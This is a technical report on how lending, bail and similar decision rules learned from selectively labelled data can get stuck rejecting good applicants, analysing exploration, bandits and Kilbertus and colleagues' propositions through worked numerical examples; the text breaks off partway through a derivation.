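# Exploration in sequential policy learning: how rejecting every uncertain case can preserve a bad decision rule

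## Decisions that determine which outcomes are observed

A lender has to decide on a loan application before it knows whether the applicant will repay. It finds out over the following months or years, but only if it grants the loan. Its repayment records therefore cover only the people it chose to lend to, so its earlier decisions determine which outcomes it can use when it revises its lending criteria.

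Sequential policy learning is the study of how to improve a decision rule over repeated rounds, where each round's decisions produce the data for the next. Exploration here means accepting some people whom the current rule would reject, to observe their outcomes.

Judges who decide on bail are in much the same position as the lender. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that a defendant who stays in jail until the trial cannot miss the court date. The data behind tools that predict missed court dates therefore come only from defendants who were released before trial. An employer learns how well someone works by hiring them. In Allegheny County, workers on a child maltreatment hotline decide which of more than 15,000 calls a year warrant an investigation. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under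 selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, had 83,311 referrals from this hotline, but they could see whether a child was placed outside the home in the next 730 days only if a worker had screened the call in for investigation.

Fraud inspection also fits this pattern. An insurer learns whether a claim is fraudulent by investigating it, and pays the other claims without investigating them. The decision that reveals the outcome is usually called "acceptance", or the favourable decision, but these terms are awkward here because an investigation doesn't favour the claimant.

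An insurance claim is honest or fraudulent whether or not anyone investigates it, whereas a refused loan has no repayment outcome. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) covers both situations with one framework. They are about equally bad for someone trying to learn from past data, because the outcome is missing either way. In practice the insurer is probably a little better off, because it can still investigate an old claim, while a lender cannot go back and make a loan it refused in 2019.

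### The rule and its cutoff

A policy, or rule, maps a person's features x (income, credit history and so on) to π(x), the probability that the person gets the loan. Most lending rules use only the values 0 and 1, but the definition also covers a lender that decides by tossing a coin, for which π(x) = 1/2.

To compare policies one needs to know what a good loan is worth relative to a bad one. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, put this into a single number c between 0 and 1. A repaid loan earns 1 − c, a default costs c, and a rejection earns 0. If a person repays with probability p, the expected gain from lending to them is

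p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c

so lending gains money when p is above c and loses money when p is below it. That makes c the break-even rate. One can convert any loan into these units. A lender that earns $100 in interest on a good loan and loses $1,000 on a bad one breaks even when ten loans in eleven come good, so its c is about 0.91. Kilbertus and colleagues work an example with c = 0.7, and the same figure will do here.

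Averaging over everyone who applies, including the people who get nothing, gives the utility of a policy:

U(π) = E[ π(x) · (p(x) − c) ]

Here p(x) is the true success rate of people with features x, and E is the average over all applicants. Suppose a lender sorts its applicants into three bands by credit score.

| Band | Share of applicants | True repayment rate | Expected gain per loan at c = 0.7 |
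|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 50% | 90% | +0.2 |
| Middle | 30% | 80% | +0.1 |
| Lower | 20% | 50% | −0.2 |

Lending only to the upper band yields 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 per applicant. Adding the middle band raises this to 0.13. Adding the lower band then lowers it to 0.09, below the yield from the upper band alone.

A lender that knows the true rates can easily find the best policy. Each kind of applicant contributes an independent term to the average, so the lender can maximise the terms one at a time, accepting with certainty wherever p(x) reaches c and rejecting everyone else. Deciding the middle band by coin toss would lose half of the 0.03 it brings in. A rule that accepts exactly those people whose predicted success rate reaches a cutoff is called a deterministic threshold rule. Kilbertus and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, note that if fairness also requires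 the lender to accept two groups at equal rates, the best rule is still a threshold rule, though the cutoff may differ between the groups.

The argument relies on the lender having enough money for every loan worth making, and on every rejection having the same value, whoever is rejected. The second assumption is questionable, because one might want to penalize a lender for turning away somebody who would have repaid, or a court for jailing somebody who would have turned up for trial. But Kilbertus and colleagues observe that nobody could compute such a penalty from the data, since it depends on the outcomes that the rejections prevented. This is part of the reason for setting the value of a rejection to zero.

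The lender does not know p(x), so it applies the cutoff to a prediction it made from past loans.

### Selective labels

In machine learning, the recorded outcome of a case is its label. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, introduced the term "selective labels" for data in which earlier decisions determine which cases have labels. They wanted to compare the predictions of algorithms with those of human decision-makers such as bail judges, but the judges' decisions had already determined which defendants could be used for the comparison. The defendants whom judges release are not a random sample of all defendants. Lenders work on the same problem under the name "reject inference". The 2017 term is still current, and D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, uses it for the problem of evaluating a new system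 on data that the old system produced.

De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the problem with two probabilities. The lender wants P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that a person with features X repays. Training on past loans estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the probability that such a person repays *given that somebody decided to lend to them*. The two can differ when a loan officer knew something that isn't in the file. For example, the officer may have met the applicants and picked the more reliable ones among those with the same credit history.

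But if the file contains everything the officer used, the two probabilities agree for every kind of person who sometimes gets a loan. For a kind of person who never gets one, the data contain no information about P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1). A trained model will still output a number for such people by extrapolating from everybody else, and that number may or may not be accurate. Standard statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples assume that every kind of person had some chance of being sampled. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this assumption is rarely reasonable under selective labels. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so there may be no released defendants of that kind to learn from. Exploration can help fill this gap in the data, but it does much less about the loan officer's private knowledge, which Kilbertus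 and colleagues assume doesn't exist.

In ordinary supervised learning, the learner gets a label for every case, and the cases come from the same population that the model will later be used on. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example of how much it can matter when these conditions do not hold. Applicants come in two types, x = −1 (90%) and x = +1 (10%), and all of them would repay. The lender's model has one adjustable number θ, which lies between 0 and some maximum B. It gives each applicant a score of θx, where a higher score means a higher predicted chance of repayment, and the lender accepts anyone whose score is at least 0.

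If the lender sees labels for everybody, the best fit is θ = 0, because any larger value would lower the predictions for the 90% of applicants with x = −1, who would repay. At θ = 0, everybody scores 0 and gets a loan. Now suppose the lender starts from any θ above 0 and sees labels only for the people it accepts. It accepts only applicants with x = +1, who all repay, so the value of θ that best fits their labels is the largest one available, B. The lender therefore rejects 90% of applicants, all of whom would repay, and retraining lowers its predictions for them further.

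The model in this example is too crude to express "everyone repays", which is partly why the example is so striking. Still, even this model would accept everybody if it were trained on a full set of labels. Adding a million more repayment records from the x = +1 applicants would not lead it to do so.

### A bandit with one uninformative action

The multi-armed bandit is a closer relative of the lender's problem. Researchers have studied it since the 1930s, according to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's (2012) survey, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts, picks one in each round, and sees what that machine pays. With full feedback, the gambler would also see what the other machines would have paid. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) concludes that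 a bandit learner cannot directly assess an action it does not take. In a contextual bandit, the learner also sees features before choosing, much as a lender sees an application.

The terms "explore" and "exploit" come from this setting. Exploiting means taking the action that looks best on current evidence, while exploring means taking an action that may well be worse in order to learn from the result.

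Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, model lending as a contextual bandit with two actions. Accepting an applicant earns a reward of 1 if the applicant repays and −1 otherwise, so the lender breaks even when the probability of repayment is one half. Rejecting always earns 0, which the lender knows in advance. In a standard bandit, the learner gets information about whichever action it takes. Here, a lender who rejects an applicant learns nothing about the applicant and nothing new about the reward for rejecting. Because only accepting provides information, this setting is called "one-sided feedback". Theorists first studied it as "apple tasting".

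Kilbertus and colleagues are more reluctant to make the comparison. They write that the typical bandit setting "differs fundamentally" from theirs, since work on bandits usually leaves out both fairness constraints and selective labels. It is not clear that this difference matters much. They borrow techniques from the bandit literature themselves, and the lender's problem fits the definition of a contextual bandit as long as a rejection has a fixed and known payoff, although it is a special case that most bandit research was not written for.

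The standard score for a bandit learner is its regret, the total gain it has lost compared with using the best rule from the start. For the lender with three bands, every middle-band applicant it rejects adds 0.1 to its regret, and every lower-band applicant it accepts adds 0.2. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) uses the same kind of measure for an employer who pays a fixed cost c for each hire. Each wrong decision adds the difference between the applicant's expected revenue and c, whether the mistake was hiring or rejecting the applicant. Regret therefore includes the gain lost by turning away good applicants, even though that loss never appears in the employer's or lender's accounts.

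A greedy learner only exploits. One example is a lender that refits its model every quarter on the loans made so far, then lends to whoever reaches the cutoff. There are decent reasons to be greedy. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) mention that exploration can be wasteful and risky for the person subjected to it, while the benefits mostly go to people who come later. They add that it takes extra engineering, which a company has to be willing to pay for.

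Suppose, though, that the lender begins with five trial loans in the middle band, and only three of the five borrowers repay. With a true repayment rate of 80%, the chance of three or fewer repayments is about 26%. The lender's estimate for the band is now 60%, which is below 70%, so a greedy lender stops lending to the middle band. It then gets no new repayment data for the band, and the estimate stays at 60%. Its regret grows by 30 units for every thousand applicants for as long as it stays in business. Each rejection still looks reasonable given the lender's own evidence, because at a 60% repayment rate another middle-band loan would lose 0.1 on average.

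The best rule for this lender is deterministic, meaning it leaves nothing to chance: it accepts everyone in the upper and middle bands and rejects everyone in the lower one. To discover this, the lender has to make loans that it would reject based on its current estimates. Kilbertus and colleagues show the same problem in general. Even when the best policy is deterministic, a learner that starts from a deterministic rule may be unable to reach it without temporarily using a policy that gives everyone some chance of acceptance. However, Slivkins and colleagues show that a greedy learner sometimes finds the best rule, because the outcomes it observes for some cases tell it enough about the others. This lender would be in that position if repayments in the upper band reliably predicted repayments in the middle one.

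## Why a rule cannot see its mistakes among the people it rejects

The greedy lender gave up on its middle band after five trial loans went worse than expected, but the problem can arise without bad luck. A lender that has never lent to the middle band knows even less about it, and a million more loans in the upper band may not help. The reason depends on which population the lender's records sample.

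### The induced distribution

Let P(x, y) be the true distribution of features and outcomes among everyone who applies, with y = 1 for a person who would repay. The lender uses a policy π₀. A person with features x and outcome y enters its records by applying, which has probability P(x, y), and then getting the loan, which has probability π₀(x). (This assumes that the decision depends only on x, plus perhaps a coin toss.) Multiplying the two, and dividing by the overall acceptance rate so that the result sums to one, gives

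P_π₀(x, y) = P(y | x) · π₀(x) · P(x) / E[π₀(x)]

Kilbertus and colleagues say that the policy "induces" this distribution.

The acceptance probability affects how often each kind of applicant appears in the data, but it doesn't change P(y | x). If the lender halves the probability for one kind of applicant, it gets half as many records of them and needs twice as long to learn the same amount. If it lowers the probability to zero, it gets no records of them, so waiting doesn't help.

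Kilbertus and colleagues point out that data from a suboptimal policy are not the random sample that the usual guarantees for trained models require. They suggest this may be one reason prediction errors are often larger for minority groups.

Many lenders have a few old records from the people they now reject. *Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback* (2024) models this case by dividing applicants into a "disclosed" region, which the bank accepts, and a "censored" region, which it rejects. The bank starts with a random sample from both regions, and all later data come from the disclosed one. For example, a bank might make 100 trial loans in each of three bands of applicants, then 9,700 more in the top band only. The middle band's share of the data falls from a third to 1%, and the bank's estimate for that band is still based on the same 100 loans.

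*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) analyses the records of a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000 of them, using a scorecard built from 13 characteristics. Of the 4,000 borrowers, 169 defaulted, or about 4%. The default rate among all applicants would be 1.7% if all 5,780 rejected applicants would have repaid, and 61% if none would have. Neither extreme is plausible, and the bank rejected the applicants it thought most likely to default, so the true figure is probably above 4%. Estimating how far above requires an assumption that the repayment records can't supply. Reject inference provides such assumptions, but the paper notes earlier doubts about whether it delivers what it promises.

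### Three rules with the same score

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose from here on that the lender's applicants fall into three equal bands, A, B and C, with repayment rates of 95%, 80% and 50%. Let c be 2/3, so that a repaid loan earns 1/3 and a default costs 2/3. The lender then gains an average of 0.283 per loan in band A and 0.133 in band B, and loses an average of 0.167 in band C.

Suppose the lender has lent only to band A and now wants to use its records to choose among three rules. It can score each rule by the average gain on the recorded loans that the rule would also have made.

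| Rule | True utility per applicant | Score per observed loan, on data from band A only |
|---|---|---|
| Accept A | 0.094 | 0.283 |
| Accept A and B | 0.139 | 0.283 |
| Accept everyone | 0.083 | 0.283 |

Accepting bands A and B has a true utility nearly 50% higher than accepting A alone, and two thirds higher than accepting everyone. But the records contain only band A loans, which all three rules accept, so the rules get the same score. Recording more band A loans would make the estimate of 0.283 more precise, but the rules would still get the same score.

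Now suppose that band B repays at 40%. Accepting A and B would then earn only 0.006 per applicant, and the lender would do best to accept A alone. The lender's records would look the same as before. No statistical method that uses only these records can pick the right rule in both cases, because the right rule is different in each.

Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, constructs a similar pair of scenarios for predictors. Everyone has the same features, and outcomes are recorded for a quarter of the population, split evenly between zeros and ones. One predictor always outputs zero and another always outputs one, so each is wrong on half of the recorded outcomes. If every hidden outcome is a zero, the first predictor is wrong about 12.5% of the population and the second about 87.5%. If every hidden outcome is a one, these figures swap. (Mansouri compares the average loss over the worst half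 of cases, which reverses in the same way.) The lender's problem is slightly different, because in Mansouri's example hidden and recorded outcomes can differ even among people with identical features. In both examples, though, unlimited data of the same kind would not show which scenario is true.

The lender can still calculate a range of possible earnings. If band B's repayment rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, accepting A and B earns between −0.128 and 0.206 per applicant, against a known 0.094 for accepting A alone. This range is too wide to be useful. But if the lender learns from another bank's experience that people like those in band B repay at least 70% of the time, adding the band gains at least 0.011 per applicant, and the lender can decide to accept it without making any trial loans. Valdrighi and colleagues build a training method on intervals of this sort. It uses the real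 outcomes of accepted applicants and assigns each rejected applicant a pessimistic loss, based on the range in which that person's repayment probability could lie.

Mansouri's bounds instead assume a limit on how far the odds of repayment can differ between observed and hidden cases with the same features. If half of the observed borrowers repay and the odds can differ by at most a factor of two, then between one third and two thirds of the hidden ones would repay. The bounds are useful when a loan officer picked among similar applicants, but not for band B, because the method also requires that every kind of person had some chance of being observed, and the lender never accepted anyone in band B.

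### What Proposition 1 proves

Kilbertus and colleagues state the general version of this problem as their Proposition 1. Suppose a group makes up a positive share of applicants and has a true success rate of at least c, but a success rate below c under the induced distribution. Then some predictive model scores as high as possible on the induced distribution, but its threshold rule has lower true utility than the best rule.

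The proof is short:

1. The best rule accepts V, since lending to V is worthwhile.
2. The starting policy π₀ rejected V.
3. A rule's score on data from π₀ depends only on what the rule does with people whom π₀ accepted. Its decisions about everybody else have weight zero.
4. Take any rule with the highest score on the data, and change it so that it rejects everyone whom π₀ rejected. By step 3, its score stays the same, so it still has the highest score.
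5. The changed rule rejects V and the best rule accepts V. They differ on a positive share of applicants, and the changed rule earns less.

In the example, V is band B, and the changed rule is "accept A".

The condition on the induced success rate is undefined if π₀ rejects everyone in V, because there are then no observed outcomes in V and the rate is zero divided by zero. The proof uses this condition only to get to step 2, so one can drop it and assume instead that π₀ rejected the group. The true success rate should also be strictly above c, because rejecting people who exactly break even does not make a rule worse. With these two changes, the proposition is that if the starting rule rejects a group that is worth lending to, then some rule that looks best on the resulting data is worse than the best rule.

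Because the proposition says "some", it doesn't imply that a learner will choose a bad rule. "Accept A and B" is the best rule and also has the highest possible score on the band A data, but those data give the lender no reason to prefer it. Four rules accept band A, including the odd one that accepts A and C, and a lender that chose among them at random would earn 0.089 per applicant on average, slightly less than if it kept accepting only band A. So the lender could reasonably stay with band A, and predicting which rule it will end up with requires knowing how its learning method treats cases unlike those in the data.

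### A simulation with credit scores

Kilbertus and colleagues illustrate the proposition with a simulated bank. The credit data come from Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which used a sample of 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003. A person counts as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months. By this measure, a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, corresponds to a default rate of 18%.

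The simulated bank can see applicants' scores but doesn't know how scores relate to repayment. Its applicants are 80% white and 20% black, and it breaks even on loans with a repayment probability of c = 0.7. It first lends only to people who score above an initial cutoff and records whether they repay. It then fits a logistic regression to this data, which converts a score into a probability of repayment along an S-shaped curve, and accepts anyone whose predicted probability is above 0.7. Kilbertus and colleagues repeated this for initial cutoffs from 500 to 800, drawing 10,000 scores each time, and estimated how well each rule did on a million simulated applicants.

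Banks that started with a low cutoff could end up with a nearly optimal rule, but those that started at 650 or above ended up with rules that Kilbertus and colleagues call "essentially useless". They chose a large sample of 10,000 to show that the problem wasn't a shortage of data, and they say that collecting more under the same cutoff would not have helped.

Kilbertus and colleagues report that these useless rules achieved demographic parity, meaning that they accepted white and black applicants at equal rates. They do not say that the rules were too strict, and a rule can achieve parity by accepting either nobody or everybody. Accepting everybody seems more likely, because most people with scores above 650 repay, so a model trained only on them has little basis for predicting that anyone will default. If so, the bank's initial caution led it to lend far too freely.

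The simulation also differs from real lending, because missing payments on *any* account is much more common than defaulting on one particular new loan. Hardt, Price and Srebro estimate that a person with the same score of 620 has about a 2% chance of defaulting on an individual new loan. The exact figure of 650 is therefore a poor guide to where an actual bank would have problems.

### Missing data and bad extrapolation

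The simulation mixes two separate problems. First, the data contain no outcomes for people below the cutoff. Second, the model applies the pattern it found above the cutoff to people below it, where the pattern doesn't hold.

So far, the only problem in the three-band example is missing data. The lender treats each band separately, so it can't learn about band B from results in band A, and no choice of model can fix this. Now suppose the lender extrapolates from a trend within band A, where the upper half repays at 96% and the lower half at 94%. It extends a straight line through these two points, so predicted repayment drops by two percentage points per half-band, to 91% for band B and 87% for band C. Both are well above the break-even rate of 67%, so the lender starts lending to everyone. Its utility falls from 0.094 to 0.083 per applicant because the loss on band C outweighs the gain from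 band B, which it was right to accept more or less by accident.

A better model would have prevented this mistake, if the lender had known which model was better. The same is true of the simulated bank. If repayment really followed a logistic curve in the score, the bank could work out the whole curve, including the part below 650, with enough data from above 650. Kilbertus and colleagues blame "imperfect prediction models" for the useless rules. The missing data made the models' flaws worse but was not their only cause. With labels from the full range of scores, the same imperfect model would probably have been good enough, as it was for the banks that started with low cutoffs.

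In the two-type example from Valdrighi and colleagues, the lender ends up rejecting 90% of applicants even though every applicant would repay, mostly because its model extrapolates from one type to the other. The model has to give the two types scores of opposite sign, so evidence that one type repays counts as evidence that the other defaults. With a cruder model that gave everyone the same score, the lender would have accepted everyone after observing only repaid loans, but this would have been right only because every applicant would in fact repay. If the rejected 90% would have defaulted, the original model would have been the right one to use, and the lender could not have told from its repayment records which situation it was in.

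Fitting several reasonable models to the same records can sometimes help tell the two causes apart. If the models' predictions are similar for accepted applicants but differ for rejected ones, the predictions for the rejected applicants come mostly from assumptions. Similar predictions for the rejected applicants can still be wrong, because all the models may share the same wrong assumption. Getting some outcomes from below the cutoff helps with both problems.

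### Which errors come to light

Suppose the lender does lend to everyone. It soon learns that lending to band C is a mistake. Among 100 loans in band C, it needs about 67 repayments to break even and can expect about 50. The chance of getting 67 or more is below one in a thousand. The lender loses around 17 units on these loans, where a unit is the difference to the lender between a repaid loan and a default. It can then reach the best rule by dropping band C and keeping band B.

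If it instead stays with band A, it loses about 44 units per thousand applicants by rejecting band B, and these rejections produce no evidence.

| Decision | The person would | Gain to the lender | Does the lender find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | repay | 1/3 | Yes |
| Accept | default | −2/3 | Yes |
| Reject | repay | 0, where it could have had 1/3 | No |
| Reject | default | 0, avoiding a loss of 2/3 | No |

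*Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) adds that a lender who accepts someone learns more than a standard bandit learner would, because the outcome also shows whether rejecting that person would have been a mistake.

Lending to band A is the right policy even though one in twenty of its borrowers defaults, so a single default is not evidence of a bad rule. The lender can identify a pattern of wrongful acceptances once it has made enough loans in a group to compare the group's repayment rate with c. It has no repayment records for the people it rejects, so it cannot find a pattern of wrongful rejections in the same way.

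This also distorts the figures a lender might use to judge itself. The lender that accepts only band A can report that 95% of its loans are repaid. If it uses its repayment records to calculate what share of good applicants it accepts, it will get 100%, since those records cover only people it accepted. The true share is 42%, because most of the people who would repay are in bands B and C. Any rule with at least one repaid loan would get 100% on this measure when tested on its own records. Liu and colleagues cite research on credit-lending algorithms which found that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented how accurate and how fair the algorithms were for everyone who applied.

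Jiang and colleagues argue that a shortage of data where the model wrongly predicts failure is a more serious danger than imbalance, which they note is commonly believed to be the main difficulty with one-sided data. They also argue that this shortage may systematically disadvantage a minority group. Imbalance means that the records contain too many good outcomes relative to the population, and standard remedies for it include giving the rarer outcome more weight in training. These remedies don't fix the shortage, because reweighting the defaults in band A doesn't add any repayments in band B.

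Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, use "censoring" for the case where a model persistently gives a whole subgroup negative predictions, so that its members never enter the training data. They stress that censoring is hard to detect and that its harms can go unmeasured. A lender can easily see that it rejects everyone in band B, but it can't tell from its repayment records whether this is a mistake. The records look the same for band C, where rejecting everyone is correct.

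Sometimes the missing outcome is recorded elsewhere. Mansouri gives the example of a hospital that wants to know which patients had a serious complication within 30 days, but has no record of those who went to other providers for treatment. It can recover some of these outcomes by linking its records with theirs. Some outcomes are more useful to recover than others. In experiments, Mansouri hid known loan repayments and then recovered about 16% of the hidden outcomes. Recovering those that most reduced the estimated uncertainty about a predictor's largest losses removed a median of 61% of this uncertainty, while recovering outcomes at random removed 16%. For a refused loan there is usually no outcome to recover, though a lender might learn something from whether the applicant repaid a similar loan from someone else.

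Kilbertus and colleagues warn that starting with a low cutoff is not a real fix, because a lender with any fixed cutoff rejects some people and never learns whether they would have repaid. This is true but slightly overstates the problem. If the initial cutoff is low enough that everyone below it really is a bad risk, the lender loses nothing by being unable to verify this, and lenient banks do well in the paper's own simulation. A lenient lender loses money on defaults but can learn from them, whereas a strict lender misses out on good loans and gets no data with which to correct itself when it next retrains.

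## How repeated retraining can fail to correct an over-strict rule

Lenders usually train their models more than once. A lender lends under one rule, adds the new repayment records to its data, refits the model and lends under the new rule. This routine can correct an over-strict rule only if some update lets in people whom the previous rule turned away. For some learners this never happens, even though every round adds data.

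### The sequential task

Kilbertus and colleagues describe the routine with an initial policy π₀, a class of policies that the lender is willing to use, and an update rule A. In each round the lender uses its current policy πₜ, collects a dataset Dₜ from the people it accepts, and computes the next policy:

πₜ₊₁ = A(πₜ, Dₜ)

This is called a sequential policy learning task. The class contains only deterministic threshold rules, which is less restrictive than it sounds, because any deterministic rule is a threshold rule for a model that outputs 1 for everyone the rule accepts and 0 for everyone else.

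We can describe such a rule by the set of people it rejects, W₀(π). In the three-band example, the rule "accept A" rejects bands B and C, and the best rule rejects only C.

An update is non-exploring if the new rule accepts nobody whom the old rule rejected. In symbols,

W₀(πₜ) ⊆ W₀(πₜ₊₁)

so the rejected set can stay the same or grow, but nobody ever leaves it. Kilbertus and colleagues give this definition correctly in words, but the formula they print has the inclusion the other way round. By their formula, a lender that went from rejecting {B, C} to rejecting only {C} would count as non-exploring, although it has just started lending to band B and has in fact found the best rule. Their next result would then be false. The verbal definition is the one the proof needs.

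### Proposition 2

Suppose the first rule is stricter than the best rule π⋆, meaning that it rejects everyone whom π⋆ rejects and also some people whom π⋆ accepts. Number the updates 1 to T, and suppose that update t is non-exploring with probability at least 1 − δₜ. Then

Pr[π_T ≠ π⋆] ≥ 1 − (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T)

The proof goes as follows:

1. Take a group V that π⋆ accepts and π₀ rejects.
2. If every update is non-exploring, V never leaves the rejected set. The lender still rejects V after update T, so π_T is not the best rule.
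3. The lender can therefore have reached π⋆ only if at least one of the T updates was exploring.
4. Update t is exploring with probability at most δₜ, so the chance that at least one of them was is at most the sum of the δₜ.

Kilbertus and colleagues use ">" where this report uses "≥". The strict inequality fails when every δₜ is zero, because it would require a probability greater than 1. An intermediate step in their proof also reverses an inclusion, but the result holds once both errors are corrected.

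The proposition assumes that the first rule is stricter than the best one, but Step 1 of the proof only needs the first rule to wrongly reject some group. The rule can be too lenient with other groups. For example, a lender that starts by lending to bands A and C is too lenient with C and too strict with B. Non-exploring updates can get it to stop lending to C, but they will never get it to lend to B.

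The usefulness of the bound depends on the values of δₜ. If a lender estimates each band separately, every δₜ is zero, so the lender is certain to remain wrong forever.

Suppose instead that the lender assumes band B repays 30 percentage points less often than band A, when the true gap is 15, and that it refits each time on the latest round only. In a typical round, band A repays at 95%, so the lender predicts 65% for band B, which is below its cutoff of two thirds, and keeps rejecting it. When band A by chance repays at 96.7% or better, the prediction for band B reaches the cutoff and the lender tries lending to it.

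With 100 loans per round, each round has a 26% chance of being lucky, and the lower bound on the probability that the lender is still wrong falls to zero after four updates. With 1,000 loans per round, the chance of a lucky round is about 0.6%, and the bound is still 70% after 50 updates. With 10,000, lucky rounds practically never happen. Larger samples therefore make this lender less likely to find the best rule. Noise in small samples causes some accidental exploration, and better estimates for band A remove it without correcting the false assumption about band B.

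Once the sum of the δₜ reaches 1, the bound gives no information, but the lender may still be using the over-strict rule. If each round's data are fresh, one can multiply the probabilities of non-exploring updates instead of adding the δₜ. For the lender with 100 loans per round, the chance of four non-exploring updates in a row is still about 30%. Even an exploring update may not lead to the best rule, since the lender might approve the wrong applicants.

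### Learners that change only after a mistake

Kilbertus and colleagues identify "error-based" algorithms as learners that make non-exploring updates. These algorithms change their decision rule only if it makes mistakes on the training data. When it makes none, the next rule is the same as the last one, so the update is trivially non-exploring.

Their example, gradient boosted trees, is imperfect. This method adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones.

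A model trained in the usual way to predict probabilities can keep changing even when all its decisions were right. For example, if it gave a loan a 90% chance of being repaid and the loan was repaid, the prediction was still 10 percentage points below the outcome, and training can adjust the model to reduce that error. The perceptron, an early linear classifier, is a simpler case because it adjusts its weights only after it misclassifies something.

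In a lender's records, zero error means that everyone who got a loan repaid it.

Kilbertus and colleagues' Corollary 3 applies Proposition 2 to these learners, but with the wrong condition. Under the corollary, an error-based learner will never get from a rule that makes no errors on the *true* distribution to the best rule if the two differ. Without a fairness constraint, they cannot differ, because a rule with no errors accepts everyone who would repay and rejects everyone who would default, and no rule can earn more than that. With a fairness constraint, the corollary has some content, because a perfect rule may accept two groups at different rates, and the best rule under the constraint may then be a different one. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, Kilbertus's 2021 doctoral thesis, repeats both the corollary and the reversed inclusion unchanged.

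The corollary makes sense if the zero error refers to the induced distribution, meaning the people the rule accepts. Suppose they all repay but the rule is still not the best one. The best rule accepts all of these people too, since they are certain to repay, so the current rule must be stricter than the best one. Its records contain no errors, so an error-based learner does not change it, and every δₜ is zero.

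This result is fairly narrow. One borrower in twenty defaults even in band A, so the chance of seeing no defaults is 36% after 20 loans and 0.6% after 100. Once a default occurs, an error-based learner changes something, but the definition of such a learner doesn't specify what. A lender that keeps its bands separate can only become more pessimistic about band A. A model that links the bands might also raise or lower its prediction for band B. Kilbertus and colleagues write that learning with deterministic threshold rules is "guaranteed to fail" for error-based algorithms without fairness constraints. That is true for a lender that has seen no defaults, but too strong for most others.

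### Models that extrapolate

A model that extrapolates can violate the assumption behind Proposition 2, because it may start accepting people it has no data on. The bank in Kilbertus and colleagues' credit-score simulation probably did this. It seems to have gone from a cutoff of 650 to lending to nearly everybody, in which case its first update was already a form of exploration. The simulation ends after that update, but by a second one the bank would have had repayment records from below 650, and its model would probably have improved a good deal. The simulation therefore illustrates how a single round of training can go wrong, but it is not an example of the permanent trap.

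The same thing happens with three bands when the lender extends a straight line from the two halves of band A and, as a result, lends to everyone. In the next round it sees that band B repays at 80% and band C at 50%, so it stops lending to band C and has the best rule after two updates. Lending to everyone for one round cost it 0.011 per applicant compared with lending only to band A.

Extrapolation can also move the model in the wrong direction. In the two-type example from Valdrighi and colleagues, every update is certain to be non-exploring. They prove that retraining only on accepted cases can end arbitrarily far from the solution that full labels would give, even though the lender's decisions don't affect the population. This distance is measured in the model's parameter, and the harm to applicants doesn't grow with it, because the lender rejects the same 90% of them at any parameter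 value above zero.

### How a greedy learner can become too strict by itself

Proposition 2 starts from a rule that is already too strict. A greedy learner that starts without bias can also end up with such a rule, as the lender did after five unlucky trial loans.

Jiang and colleagues prove that repeated retraining can fail to correct an over-strict rule for a learner that begins by accepting a random sample of applicants. A tenth of the population shares a profile v that has no features in common with anyone else's, so other people's outcomes give no information about this group. Each outcome is a number with random noise of standard deviation 1. After the learner sees m people with profile v, its estimate for them has a standard error of 1/√m. If their true value is above the cutoff by at most 1/√m, the estimate has at least a 16% chance of falling below the cutoff. The learner then rejects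 the profile permanently, and its expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

A bigger initial sample helps in one respect, because the theorem then covers only groups very close to the cutoff, where each wrong rejection does little harm. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the situation could arise in a population of two subgroups whose features barely overlap.

In the simplest case, one can calculate the exact chance of getting trapped. Suppose band B is the lender's only market. Its true repayment rate is 80% and the break-even rate is two thirds, so the best policy is to lend to everyone. The lender doesn't know the repayment rate, so it starts with a prior, a probability distribution expressing its beliefs before it has any data. The Beta distribution is a convenient choice. A Beta(2,1) prior is equivalent to having seen two imaginary repayments and one imaginary default.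 The lender adds each real outcome to these counts and estimates the repayment rate as the number of repayments divided by the total. This is the greedy algorithm that *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes for actions that either succeed or fail.

The lender makes a loan whenever its estimate is at least two thirds, which is the same as having at least twice as many repayments as defaults. Define its margin as

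x = repayments − 2 × defaults

counting the imaginary outcomes. With a Beta(2,1) prior, the margin starts at 0. Each loan raises it by 1 with probability 0.8 and lowers it by 2 with probability 0.2, so it rises by 0.4 per loan on average. If it ever drops below 0, the lender stops lending for good.

### The chance of stopping forever

Let s(x) be the chance that a lender with margin x never stops. It is zero for any negative x. For the rest, consider what the next loan can do:

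s(x) = 0.8 · s(x + 1) + 0.2 · s(x − 2)

Writing the left side as 0.8 · s(x) + 0.2 · s(x) and rearranging gives

0.8 · [s(x + 1) − s(x)] = 0.2 · [s(x) − s(x − 2)]

Now add up these equations for x = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to some large number N. Almost everything cancels, and what remains is

0.8 · [s(N + 1) − s(0)] = 0.2 · [s(N) + s(N − 1)]

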